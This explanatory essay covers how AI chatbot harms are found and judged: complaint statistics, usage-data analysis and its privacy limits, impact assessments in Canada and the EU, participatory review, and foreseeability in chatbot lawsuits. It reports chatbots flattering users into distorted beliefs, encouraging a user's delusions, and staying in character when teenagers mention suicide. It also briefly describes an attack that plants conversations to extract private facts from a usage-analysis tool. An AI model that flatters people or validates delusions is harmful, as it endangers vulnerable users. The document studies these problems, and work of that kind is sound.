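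People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery have little reason to complain about it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. If the company had relied only on the number of complaints, it might have made the chatbot more sycophantic again.

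Researchers can also report flaws that ordinary users would never notice, though in the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, a report often reaches only one company. Lawsuits are much slower but harder to ignore. OpenAI had faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. Whatever the courts decide, a suit can make chat logs and a detailed sequence of events public. Its claims remain allegations until someone tests them, and counts of lawsuits miss families who can't find a lawyer.

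### Finding a signal in biased reports

Drug regulators have long worked with reports of this kind. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but many cases, an unknown number, go unreported. Analysts therefore often compare reports with other reports. For example, the *reporting odds ratio* measures whether a problem is more common in reports about one product than in reports about others.

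The following figures are invented. A regulator has 1,000 complaints about one chatbot and 10,000 about all the others.

| | Mention delusions | Don't mention delusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The odds that a complaint mentions delusions are 30 to 970 for this chatbot and 60 to 9,940 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio:

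(30 / 970) / (60 / 9,940) ≈ 5.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions are equally prominent in both sets of complaints. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.3 to 8.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The ratio corrects for differences in how readily users complain overall. If this chatbot's users are twice as likely to complain about anything, both the 30 and the 970 double, and the ratio stays the same. It doesn't correct for biases that affect only one kind of complaint. If a news story about delusions prompted 15 of the 30 reports, the ratio without them would be about 2.6.

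A ratio of 5.1 is a *signal*, a reason to investigate, and not a rate. It doesn't show that this chatbot's users are five times as likely to have delusions, because it doesn't account for the number of users. Suppose this chatbot has 50 million users and the others have 100 million between them. Both groups then produce 0.6 reports of delusions per million users. The ratio is high only because this chatbot's users send fewer complaints about everything else, about 19 per million compared with 99. If the same reports came from fewer users of this chatbot, its rate of delusion reports would be higher than the others', but the ratio would still be 5.1.

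The regulator would next remove duplicate reports, read the rest and ask the company for usage data. If delusions follow a particular update or become more common with longer conversations, the case against the chatbot gets stronger. Researchers could also test whether the chatbot validates delusional statements more readily than its competitors do.

A low ratio is weak evidence of safety. If every chatbot caused delusions at the same rate, the ratio would be about 1 for all of them. The method can find a product that stands out but can miss a hazard the whole industry shares, and sycophancy may well be one.

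AI regulators would also need a large pool of complaints, sorted into the same categories for every company. The public incident databases are a poor substitute because they contain too few cases and over-represent well-known products. Companies have many more complaints, but each sees mainly its own.

### Privacy and company control

The strongest objection to searching usage data is that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, often without expecting anyone to study what they wrote. Even if analysts see only summaries, these might reveal too much. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could extract private medical facts from synthetic chats by planting conversations in a local copy of Clio.

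Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible and described protections it was exploring. The company also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the summaries from a recent study, and they could not identify any user in two weeks. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, since an attacker would have to get them through random sampling and several reviews. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough.

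I think the objection justifies strict limits on analysis but not a ban. OpenAI failed to search for distress, so it did not know how many users were in trouble, and this did not help those users. One such limit is the minimum number of users per group. Anthropic plans to raise it substantially, which will make people harder to identify but will also hide more of the rare harms.

Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool to enforce its rules. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This may be necessary to stop a criminal network, but a company that used the same method to find lonely or suicidal users would need a separate justification, and probably a plan for helping them.

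A different problem is that the company deciding what to measure also profits from heavy use. In October 2025, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. A finding that the heaviest users fare worst is awkward for a company with that goal.

Outside researchers have begun to study usage data on a small scale. In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, contrary to earlier research suggesting that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The researchers chose their own questions and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

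But Anthropic chose the partners, removed or edited a small share of the results, and had the final say on what data to share. The researchers never saw a conversation, so they couldn't check whether Claude had summarised it correctly. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Letting a few vetted outsiders read a sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it would help catch such errors, though the sample would be less representative of all users.

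## Impact assessments and the people affected

Usage data show a harm only after people have begun to suffer it. An *impact assessment* is a structured inquiry into whom a planned system could affect and how, and it usually comes before launch. It starts from one system in one setting and the people there, whereas somebody using a general list of risks still has to apply categories such as "unfair discrimination" to the case.

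Suppose a benefits agency plans to score every claim for likelihood of fraud and stop payments on the highest-scoring claims while staff investigate them. An agency working from a general list of AI risks would check the scores for bias and the database for leaks. Someone who starts from how the benefits office works might first ask what an honest mother will live on during the investigation. Stopping her payments causes that harm, so it would remain even if the scores were equally accurate for every group.

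### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support a decision, so a fraud score would count even if officials decided every case. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada (2025) published an assessment of a system that selects employers of temporary foreign workers for inspection, although human investigators judge whether the employers broke the rules.

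According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments answer them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results. The scoring has four steps:

1. Answers about risk earn up to 169 points, which make up the *raw impact score*.
2. Answers about mitigation earn up to 77 points.
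3. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

The level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists some of these duties from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

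| Level | Score | Outside review | Notice to clients | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | May be automated | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | May be automated | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | Human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | Human | Treasury Board |

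### Two officials score the fraud system

Published assessments show how many points each answer earned. The example below uses points from version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which had a maximum raw score of 126, according to an older Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page. Two invented officials score the same fraud system. They agree that it uses personal information from several databases, connects to other IT systems and leaves the final decision to a human, but they disagree about its effects on people. "Moderate" is assumed to earn two points in each area of impact.

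| Question | Optimistic official | Cautious official |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed answers on data, purpose and automation | 23 | 23 |
| Is there intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | No, 0 | Yes, 3 |
| Are clients particularly vulnerable? | No, 0 | Yes, 3 |
| Does the system make judgements? | No, 0 | Yes, 4 |
| Are the effects reversible? | Yes, 1 | Likely, 2 |
| How long do they last? | Briefly, 1 | Briefly, 1 |
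| Effects on rights, dignity, health and income | Little, 4 | Moderate, 8 |
| Effect on the environment | Little, 1 | Little, 1 |
| **Total** | **30 (24%, Level I)** | **45 (36%, Level II)** |

Under the optimistic official's answers, the agency doesn't have to tell claimants about the score or have an outside expert review it. The cautious official's answers require both, but they still don't require a human to make the final decision. If the agency later automated that decision, it would have to reassess the system, and the extra points might not raise it to Level III.

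The points also reflect some odd priorities. Connecting to another IT system adds four points, while raising the effect on people's dignity from "little" to "moderate" adds one. In the current version, data questions can still add slightly more points than impact questions (55 against 52). Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that never looked into a problem can score lower than one that found it.

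More recent questions are better at finding hazards. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about which clients will be worst affected and what happens to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks. Departments must also say whether they have checked for *proxies*, variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Having to describe the proxies in a fraud score makes an official look for them.

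### The European questions

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. An agency might argue that a score used only to select claims for investigation does not grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

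Assessors describe six things and don't calculate a score. The benefits agency might answer as follows:

1. **The process in which it will use the system.** Staff stop payments on high-scoring claims and reclaim a full year's benefit if they find an error.
2. **How long and how often.** Every new claim gets a score, for at least three years.
3. **Who is likely to be affected.** Claimants, their children, and nurseries that lose their fees.
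4. **The specific risks of harm to them.** Families fall behind on rent, and migrants attract more investigations than other claimants.
5. **Human oversight.** A caseworker sees the score but not the reasons for it.
6. **What it will do if harm occurs.** Claimants can complain, and the agency promises an answer within six months.

The first and last answers together show a serious problem, because a family can lose its home in less than six months. The Canadian questionnaire could miss this, since a department can truthfully report that it has a complaints process. The third answer includes children and nurseries, which are not the agency's clients.

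But the EU assessment depends on how thoroughly the agency investigates. Article 27 has no direct equivalent to the Canadian questions about proxies and doesn't require the agency to consult claimants. The assessment's central concept, "risk to fundamental rights", is also unsettled. d.pia.lab (2025), a research group in Brussels, told the European Commission that it remained unclear in the Act. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes elements for a model template, and *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the assessment in five phases.

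The duty does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for some systems, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal.

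The amendments also let agencies refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the work. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that agencies could use this as a shortcut and assess only data protection. For the fraud score, the assessment might then cover the use of nationality data but leave out the unpaid rent.

### The Council of Europe's method

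The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a third instrument in November 2024. HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts:

- A *context-based risk analysis* looks at the system, its setting and the people it could affect, and helps the organisation decide how much further work is needed.
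- A *stakeholder engagement process* identifies those people and plans how to involve them. Staff also reflect on how their own backgrounds might limit what they see.
- A *risk and impact assessment* judges how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
- A *mitigation plan* sets out what the organisation will do and how people can seek redress.

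Of the three instruments, HUDERIA gives affected people the clearest role, but it is also the easiest to ignore because no agency has to use it. Its coverage of the rule of law would help in assessing the fraud score, since assessors would have to consider whether a claimant without a lawyer could challenge a decision in practice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

These instruments might have caught the problems in a real case similar to the invented one. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the caseworkers who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores.

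The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could lead to a demand for a whole year's benefit, and many families fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

| What went wrong | Canadian questionnaire | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The model used nationality | The 2025 text covers protected characteristics and proxies, but version 0.10.0 had no such question | Depends on whether assessors think of it as a specific risk |
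| Caseworkers couldn't see reasons for a score | Covered by questions on explanation | Covered if the description of human oversight is honest |
| Small errors led to huge repayments | Partly covered by questions on reversibility and wrongful inclusion | Covered if assessors describe the whole process, including recovery |
| Appeals often failed | A department can answer "yes" to having an appeals process | Covered only if assessors examine how complaints work in practice |

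The last row is the most worrying. In the published Canadian assessments, an appeals process earns two mitigation points. The Dutch authority could have claimed those points throughout the scandal because parents could appeal, even though the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

An assessment of the model alone would also have missed much of the harm. Investigators had suspected whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the repayment rule applied regardless of how a parent came under suspicion. Removing nationality from the model would not have fixed either problem.

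Asking parents would probably have helped more than any technical question. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017, more than three years before the government fell. The 2025 Canadian text includes a question about harms that clients, journalists or auditors have already raised with the existing service. From 2017 at the latest, an honest answer would have mentioned the ruined families. However, neither the Canadian tool nor Article 27 existed when the Dutch model started, and the right question is much easier to choose in hindsight.

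### Finding risks or filling in a form

All the optimistic official's answers match those in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that handles unemployment benefits. Officials have to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives. The system predicts which recalculations would change someone's payment, so that the department can close the rest.

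The department answered that people claiming these benefits were not particularly vulnerable, and it consulted nobody outside the government. It pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including two that were supposed to explain why the system would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It answered that the algorithm was not difficult to explain, and later that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions.

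The assessment did identify one harm, which is that in the worst case the system could close the claim of someone who was owed more money. The department rated the economic impact as "little to none" and said the model identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. Staff spot-check some closed claims and recalculate any claim that a client asks about. But a Level I system requires no notice, so an underpaid client may have no reason to ask.

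Employment and Social Development Canada had earlier assessed a closely related model, which scored 27 and was rated Level II. The newer assessment gave a score of 30 but a rating of Level I, probably because the questionnaire's maximum score had risen. At Level I, peer review and notice to clients were no longer required. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the team in charge of the tool calls it a work in progress. Revising the tool is sensible, but it can change the duties that apply to a system even if nobody has made the system safer.

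Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* is more thorough. It covers an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay problems. The department recognised that its clients were vulnerable and that the assistant made judgements. The assistant's raw score of 54 fell to 46 after the deduction for mitigation, but both scores fall in Level II. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because staff would enjoy their work more, and the questionnaire added two points of risk for this benefit.

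Three assessments from two departments are too few to show how common such answers are, but they show that departments can complete and publish an assessment without looking very hard for problems. Organisations can also have reasons to complete an assessment that don't depend on whether they find any. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018), written while the tool was being developed, lists evidence of due diligence, which can limit liability, among the merits of impact assessments.

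Publishing the assessments is still valuable because outsiders can find the repeated paragraph and the contradictory answers. But publication works only if departments comply, which was a concern from the start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

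### From consultation to shared control

*Participatory identification* means that people whom a system could affect help to find and describe its risks. Delgado and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four degrees of participation, which could look like this for the fraud score:

- **Consult:** the agency shows claimants its plan and asks for their opinions.
- **Include:** claimants help to shape parts of the plan, such as the letter that tells people about an investigation.
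- **Collaborate:** claimants and staff decide together what to test and what the agency may do with a high score.
- **Own:** an organisation of claimants shares control of the project and can refuse to let it go ahead.

Delgado and colleagues found that most participatory AI projects did little more than consult people. The rules for governments mostly require no more than that. Canadian departments must say whether they consulted the clients who will be most affected, but they can answer "no" and explain why. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), in its guidance on peer review, recommends including affected groups "where possible" for systems at Levels II to IV.

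### Harms that experts had not listed

Several studies suggest that affected people notice harms that experts overlook. In one, Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability. The participants objected to subtle patterns, such as stories that treat disabled people as an inspiration to others or as needing rescue by someone without a disability. They rarely found the chatbot's answers blatantly offensive, so a developer who tested only for toxic language would probably have passed most of the answers they objected to.

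Mun and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to imagine uses of AI and the harms that could follow. The answers included a loss of trust in institutions, and the researchers concluded that the public's list complemented those of experts. The researchers also asked what harm might follow if nobody developed a given use, which most risk lists leave out. A benefits agency asking this question would consider the families who wait months for money because staff check claims by hand.

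In *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev and colleagues (2023) worked with Indian communities to add more than 1,000 stereotypes to those available for testing language models in an Indian context. These are mostly new examples of a known harm, but they matter because a test can't detect a stereotype it doesn't contain. The Indian participants in Singapore's red-teaming exercise went further by raising caste bias, a new category for the organisers' list.

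All of these results depend on the list that researchers use for comparison. A harm missing from a short list may be well known to specialists, and none of the studies shows that members of the public would produce a more complete list than experts would. Few claimants would think of an attacker who corrupts an AI agent's memory, for example. The evidence supports involving affected people alongside experts.

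Zhou and colleagues argue that people who start such a session with a blank page use up their energy on obvious risks. But every team in their futures-wheel experiment received examples, so the experiment can't show whether examples are better than a blank page. As with a Delphi panel, an agency could ask claimants for their own worries first and show them a list afterwards. Zhou and colleagues present their simulated stakeholders as preparation for talking to affected communities, not as a substitute for it.

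### Consultation without power

Critics argue that organisations often consult people to make a finished plan look legitimate. The Canadian scoring does little to prevent this. A department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points for its 15% deduction, and questions about consultation are worth only ten. A department that consulted nobody, inside or outside the government, could still earn the other 67 points and qualify. The deduction would lower the score of a system with 98 of 169 raw points from 58% to 49%, moving it from Level III, where a human must make the final decision, to Level II.

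Participation is also work, and Sloane and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that organisations often fail to recognise or pay for it. A claimant who spends three evenings describing how an investigation harmed her is giving the agency expertise that it would pay a consultant for. The obvious answer is to pay her too, but the agency would have to make sure that the payment didn't reduce her benefits. Some people would rather not relive the experience even if they were paid, so organisers also need other sources, such as old complaints and claimants' advocates.

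Affected people who take part in an assessment usually can't stop the project. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the system, but the city ran a pilot anyway. It found that the system had new biases and did no better than caseworkers, and it ended the project in 2023.

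One could defend the city by saying that elected officials should make such decisions, and that the pilot produced evidence the council didn't have. A small group of claimants may also not represent the rest, and a veto could block a system that would get money to most people faster. These are good arguments against giving every advisory group a veto, but they are weaker when the people who bear the risk have little influence over the officials. A reasonable compromise would be to make the agency answer each objection in public before a pilot and agree in advance on which results would end the pilot.

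### Rights and points

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make the more basic criticism that people treat risk as an objective property of AI models, although somebody has chosen what to name and measure. The language of risk, with words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards", directs attention to technical fixes and the company's exposure, and away from people's rights and who owes them a remedy. In the Dutch case, for example, "false positive" referred to a family that the state had wrongly accused of fraud.

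Scores make this worse because they allow trade-offs that rights are supposed to rule out. In the Canadian tool, a department can earn mitigation points for good record-keeping, and these reduce a total that includes harm to people's equality. If a fraud score discriminates against migrants, a better audit trail may help them prove it, but it doesn't reduce the discrimination.

Scoring can be defended on the grounds that governments have to decide which of many systems deserve the most scrutiny, and a number is a quick and fairly consistent way to do so. The Canadian score sets procedural duties and doesn't give a department permission to discriminate. Assessing systems by rights also takes judgement, since many rights can be limited for a good enough reason and officials still have to estimate how likely a violation is. The scoring would be easier to defend if certain answers, such as one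 reporting an unexplained difference in how often the system wrongly flags migrants, put a system at Level III or IV whatever its total score.

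## Reasonable foreseeability as a legal standard

A company that fails to identify a harm may later have to defend that failure in court. In most legal systems, it can't defend itself merely by saying that nobody at the company thought of the harm. A harm is *reasonably foreseeable* if a competent actor in the company's position should have anticipated it, whether or not the company did. The invented examples below distinguish this standard from three similar ideas.

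| Idea | Test | Companion chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Did someone at the company anticipate it? | An engineer warns in an email that teenagers stay up all night with the app |
| Possible | Could it happen at all? | Two users' chatbots give them the same bad advice, and they crash into each other |
| Probable | Is it more likely than not? | At least one of a million teenage users mentions self-harm this week |
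| Reasonably foreseeable | Should a competent company have anticipated it? | A teenager mentions suicide and the chatbot stays in character |

A harm can be foreseeable even if it is very unlikely to happen to any particular person. If mishandled crises lead to serious injury for one in 100,000 teenage users each year, a company with a million teenage users should expect about ten such injuries a year.

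### Whose foresight, and of what

American courts do not measure a company against its average competitor. If they did, a company could not be negligent for failing to test for dependence when none of its competitors tested for it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new devices. Manufacturers face a stricter test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of an expert, who keeps up with research and tests the product.

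The result also depends on how generally the court describes the harm, as two British cases show. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the judges described the harm as burns from a lamp, which anyone could have predicted. The boy won. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned another man. The judges treated an eruption as different from a splash, and the burned man lost. If they had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", he would probably have won.

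Whether a chatbot's harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically the harm is described. "Emotional harm to a user" is foreseeable for almost any chatbot, but an engineer can't tell from that description what to change. At the other extreme, nobody could have foreseen that a particular 14-year-old would grow attached to a particular fantasy character. A sensible middle course is to ask which risks made the conduct careless and whether the injury resulted from one of them, which is close to the approach many American courts follow. For example, "a distressed teenager confides in a character that won't break role" is specific enough to suggest a safeguard and general enough that someone could have thought of it.

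### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system as intended. Providers must also evaluate risks under *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse does not require intent to harm, so a pupil who uses an exam-marking tool as a therapist would be misusing it. An explanatory recital limits the duty to behaviour that is "readily predictable" given the system's characteristics.

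These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as do the Article 27 assessments. An ordinary companion chatbot is probably not on the list.

Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had a separate duty to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Uuk and colleagues list the examples in the Act's recitals, which include disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Teenagers' dependence on chatbots fits this definition poorly. It may affect millions of people, but much weaker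 models can cause it, so a developer could argue that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

The voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, turns the duty into a process:

1. The developer lists risks that could be systemic under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider research, experience with similar models, and known incidents and near misses.
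2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks whatever the analysis shows: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. It writes scenarios for every risk on the resulting list.

The specified risk of manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. If a chatbot is made friendly to sell subscriptions and teenagers become dependent on it, the developer would have to identify that risk in the open search in the first step, probably under public health. The specified risks set a minimum, but whether a developer finds any others depends on how thoroughly it searches.

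### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a depressive illness could qualify, though lost friendships alone would not.

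Foreseeability still matters when courts decide whether a product is defective, because they consider its reasonably foreseeable use, along with any ability to keep learning after release. It also matters in the *development risk defence*, which requires the manufacturer to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whether or not the company knew it. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the court's adviser gave the example of a Manchurian researcher who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal, and whose findings a European manufacturer might not be expected to know. Machine translation makes that excuse much weaker now. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that runs its chatbot on its own servers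 can't rely on what researchers knew at launch. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American negligence law asks whether a defendant took reasonable care, given how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a formula. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*:

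B < P × L

Suppose better crisis detection would cost the chatbot company $2 million a year and prevent all ten expected injuries, each with a loss of $1 million. Leaving it out is negligent because it would cost less than the $10 million in losses it would prevent. If the company could not reasonably have foreseen the injuries, *P* is treated as close to zero and the claim fails.

Product liability rules differ by state. Under a common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Liability for failure to warn also generally depends on what the manufacturer knew or could have known. Foreseeability can therefore matter even in claims classed as "strict" liability.

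### Does a general-purpose model make everything foreseeable?

One could argue that a developer that sells a model for any purpose should expect every purpose, so every harm is foreseeable, or that nobody can foresee anything specific about a product with unlimited uses. Ziosi and colleagues give the second argument some support by describing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for advanced models, because these models' capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the products around them.

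Neither argument is strong in the case of the mishandled crisis. By 2026, a company that makes companion chatbots could read published studies, news reports and court documents about teenagers who told chatbots they wanted to die. This use is no harder to foresee just because people use chatbots for many other things. A court would only have to ask when the crisis happened, since the case against a company in 2019 would be much weaker.

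Foreseeability is harder to judge for a new kind of misuse. In the invented Delphi study, a school nurse reported that pupils with eating disorders used the chatbot to rehearse what to tell their doctors. Before her report, the company could have foreseen that some users would hide an illness, but probably not that they would practise on its product. If the law treated everything as foreseeable, the company would be liable for missing something that all the psychiatrists and engineers on its panel also missed. After her report, the risk is known, and the company can no longer excuse itself by saying that the chatbot has unlimited uses.

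A model's unlimited uses seem to change how its developer has to look for risks more than which risks it has to predict. The developer can't list every use, but it can study how people use the model and respond to what it finds. The less it can predict before release, the more a court could reasonably expect it to monitor afterwards.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026, some plaintiffs claim that the company should have foreseen the kind of harm its chatbot's design could cause, while others claim that it should have foreseen what a particular user would do.

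In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who used Character.AI. She argued that the defendants knew, or with reasonable care should have known, what their chatbot would do, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The company replied that she had not alleged any legal duty, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

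In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case continue. Under Florida law, a duty arises when someone creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and can control it. Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, and Conway found that releasing the app had created such a risk. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

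Conway needed only a general description of the risk to find a duty, and at that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the death itself was foreseeable.

Adam Raine's parents make a similar argument against OpenAI. Their lawyer wrote that his death was the predictable result of design choices, not an "unforeseen edge case," Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's answer focused on causation. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. A court could accept this argument and still find the risk foreseeable, because a company can foresee a harm even if its product did not cause that harm in a given case.

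Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 34-year-old man who survived a suicide attempt. His lawyers allege that OpenAI "understood, or should have understood" that minors, lonely people and people with mental health disabilities would be especially likely to form attachments. They also allege that he had told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder, and that it encouraged his belief that he was Jesus even after he worried that he was delusional. If the allegations are true, his own messages contained warning signs, so the claim rests on more than a general risk.

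Most of the suits about particular users involve harm to someone else. A woman using the name Jane Doe says her former partner used ChatGPT to stalk her. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports her claims that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 after an automated safety flag, restored it after a human review, and received an abuse notice from her in November. Her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says she identified him by name and described the reports he was circulating about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it was first informed of the situation on 8 April 2026 and suspended the account that day. Much of the foreseeability question therefore depends on what the November notice contained and who read it.

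Families of the victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also claim that ChatGPT had flagged a potential threat but OpenAI failed to alert the authorities (*OpenAI sued over alleged failure to prevent mass shooting*, Daily Journal, 2026). Lawfare compares this with *Tarasoff*, a California decision under which a therapist may have to act after learning that a patient intends to hurt someone. The comparison would be fairly close if a reviewer at OpenAI had read the messages, although a therapist has far fewer patients than OpenAI has users and knows them much better.

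American courts have not yet settled how specific a chatbot company's foresight must be. Some of the rulings are about procedure. In a murder-suicide case, Courthouse News reports, a federal judge considered whether to pause the suit because of a similar one in state court. California has coordinated many of the suits over GPT-4o in a single proceeding, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says will take place in San Francisco. This should at least reduce the chance that judges answer the same question differently.

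Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over allegedly false safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as signs that the company should have known about the dangers. Iowa has added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

### Evidence of what a company should have known

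Published research can show that a risk was knowable. Dupré reports in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* that Google researchers had warned that a user could be "persuaded to take their own life". Their paper appeared months before Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI. Google is also a defendant in the Garcia case, and the paper is much stronger evidence against it than an outsider's would be, because its own staff wrote it.

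Taxonomies are weaker evidence of foreseeability. The MIT repository is so large that a lawyer could find an entry for almost any injury. An entry labeled only "overreliance" shows that somebody had thought of the category, but not that a competent company would have expected a particular product to cause a particular harm. Incident databases are better evidence because they describe actual events, and several similar incidents would make it hard for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen the next one.

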